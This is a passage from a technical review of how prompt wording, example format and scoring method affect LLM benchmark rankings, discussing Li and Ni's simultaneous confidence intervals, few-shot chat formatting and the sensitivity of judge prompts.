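For a single 95% interval, q would be 1.96. Li and Ni instead choose q so that, if there were no real differences, the largest of the 210 standardized gaps would exceed it only 5% of the time. On ARC-Easy, this gives 3.51. The gaps are correlated because each model appears in 14 pairs, and treating them as unrelated would raise q to about 3.67.

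With these wider intervals, 221 of the 270 pairs have the same winner in both settings and 16 have opposite winners. For the other 33, at least one interval includes zero, so Li and Ni name no winner. In simulations where the ranking was the same in both settings, their stricter method found the winner for 89.5% of pairs, while the averaged comparison found it for nearly all of them. But when the simulated rankings reversed, the averaged comparison gave a false overall winner for 64.6% of pairs.

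The intervals also depend on every model receiving the same configurations. Li and Ni showed this by splitting each model's configurations in half and comparing the model's results on the two halves. The averaged comparison produced a false winner in 18.7% of these tests, and their stricter method did so in 3.6%. Comparisons that give two models different wordings have the same problem, including the one by Davidson and colleagues, which used each model's five best instructions.

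### Why Llama lost accuracy with two examples

Llama-3.2-3B is one of the two models in 15 of the 16 reversals. The main experiment put the two solved examples in the same message as the question. Li and Ni also tried presenting them as earlier turns of a chat, with each question from the user and each answer from the model. The table shows Llama's percentage accuracy on ARC-Easy, with the answer options in their original order.

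| Llama-3.2-3B | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 88.3 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Two examples in the same message | 78.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 | 36.6 |
| Two examples as chat turns | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.5 |

The drop disappears when the examples are chat turns, so it comes from the format rather than the examples themselves. At least one reversal disappears too. Falcon3-3B led Llama by 19.9 points in the main two-example experiment, but with chat turns Llama leads by 1.4 points. Qwen2-1.5B wasn't in this check. It scored about 84% to 85% in both main settings, so it would need to gain about 5 points from the chat format to match Llama.

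The only reversal without Llama-3.2-3B may have the same cause. Qwen2.5-0.5B led Qwen2-0.5B by 6.1 points zero-shot but trailed by 6.9 with two examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B also lost accuracy when the examples were in the same message and gained accuracy when they were given as chat turns. The label "two-shot" is therefore incomplete, and under Li and Ni's own rule it should include the format of the examples.

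Averaging over wordings also hides how much the results differ between them. Llama's two-example average combines a 51-point drop under one wording with drops of 10 to 13 points under the other three. Publishing the score for each wording beside the average would show these differences.

### Who writes the set

A set of instructions can favor some models over others even when every model gets the same set. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares an English and a Spanish model, each with 1 billion parameters, on ARC-Easy. With the usual English labels "Question" and "Answer", the Spanish model trailed by 5.3 points. When the Spanish model was given "Pregunta" and "Respuesta" instead, the gap was 4.0 points. Averaging over a hundred English templates would probably leave the Spanish model at the same disadvantage, because every template would still be in English.

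A language model that writes the instructions could introduce a similar bias towards models that resemble it. Mizrahi and colleagues took their paraphrases from a single model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used three, but one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, belongs to the same family as one of the embedding models they ranked.

Both studies also tried instructions written by people. Mizrahi and colleagues used 7 to 12 for each of 14 tasks and found that these changed the rankings too. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen wrote ten prompts per task for the BGE models, and the scores were usually distributed much like those from the generated prompts. These results make it unlikely that machine-written text causes the sensitivity, but they don't rule out a bias towards one family. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could check for this directly with the scores they already have, by ranking the models separately on each author's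 instructions. If the three rankings agree, the author's style matters little.

### Instructions that nobody would keep

Falcon-7B's average of 0.17 on rhymes includes many instructions that a user would abandon after a few bad answers. A company that tunes its prompt has even less reason to care about those instructions. An average over all the instructions therefore understates the performance most careful users would get.

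Some instructions in a set describe the wrong task. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 10% to 16% of the generated paraphrases were incorrect, but removing them hardly changed the model rankings. Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after removal averaged at least 0.95 for every measure, excluding one task with a faulty scoring program.

Other instructions are correct but work badly for a particular model. Whether to count them depends on how much effort the user will put into finding a better one, and the measure can take that effort into account. In the invented example with instructions A, B and C, the gap between the small and the large model was 18.7 points on average, and 10 points when each model used its best instruction. A user who tries two of the three at random and keeps the better one gets an average of 59.7 from the small model and 71.7 from the large one, a gap of 12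 points. A researcher who has run the whole set can publish all of these figures without another model call.

An instruction can also look bad only because the replies are scored incorrectly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored them in two ways. On the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge, they first counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. When the model instead wrote a reply and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared it with the correct answer, accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. This change in scoring also raised the average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models from 0.30 to 0.92.

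Li and Ni score answers by the probability of the option letters, so some of their variation may come from the scoring. Llama's 36.6% under wording 4 is an obvious result to check by letting the model write its answer. A judge isn't always necessary, though. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems where a program checked whether two expressions were equivalent, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 with either method.

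A judge also needs a prompt, and the wording of that prompt can affect the results too. Maia Polo and colleagues gave a judge 100 versions of its instructions, and the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them. That judge rated open-ended replies, which is harder than recognizing a known answer. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether features of 50 judging prompts predict how well different judges agree. Length, layout, choice of verb and three other features did no better than chance, so there is no simple recipe for a reliable judging prompt.

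### Beyond the chosen set

Li and Ni's guarantee applies to their 16 configurations and questions like the ones they used. It doesn't extend to wordings someone else might write, and using more questions wouldn't change that.

They tested how well the results carry over to other wordings. When they determined the winners from two of the four wordings and checked them on the other two, 34 of 1,324 results reversed. They then wrote four new wordings after settling all their conclusions, and only 1 of the 93 clear winners on ARC-Easy lost its lead. Complete rankings were much less stable. They split the wordings in half in six ways, and the ranges of possible ranks from one half covered every model's rank in the other half in at most two of the six. Claims that one model beats another are therefore safer than a full ranking. The new wordings are a fairly mild test, because the same two researchers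 wrote all the wordings and used the same multiple-choice format.

Maia Polo and colleagues do not settle how to choose the set of instructions. Fixing it in advance stops researchers from choosing instructions after seeing the scores. But if the set is published, models may be trained on it, and Mizrahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better on instructions they had seen in training. To reduce this risk, a benchmark could publish its method for generating instructions and draw a new sample for each round of testing.

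### The cost in model calls

On ARC-Easy, Li and Ni needed 75,680 answers per model (16 configurations × 2 settings × 2,365 questions), compared with 2,365 for a single prompt. The total for all 15 models was about 1.14 million answers. One consumer graphics card was enough because each answer required only the probabilities of the next token. A model that writes 1,500 tokens per reply, as GPT-5.6 Luna did on the chess puzzles, would produce about 114 million tokens over 75,680 answers.

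A researcher who wants only the average can get it with far fewer answers by giving each question one randomly chosen instruction from the set. This takes 2,365 answers per setting, the same as a single prompt, and the standard error is at most about 1 point. For a fair comparison, every model should receive the same instruction for the same question. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the averages of four OpenAI models in a similar way, with 20 repetitions. This method reveals little about the best and worst instructions, so a researcher who wants those scores needs either the full grid or an estimate like PromptEval's.
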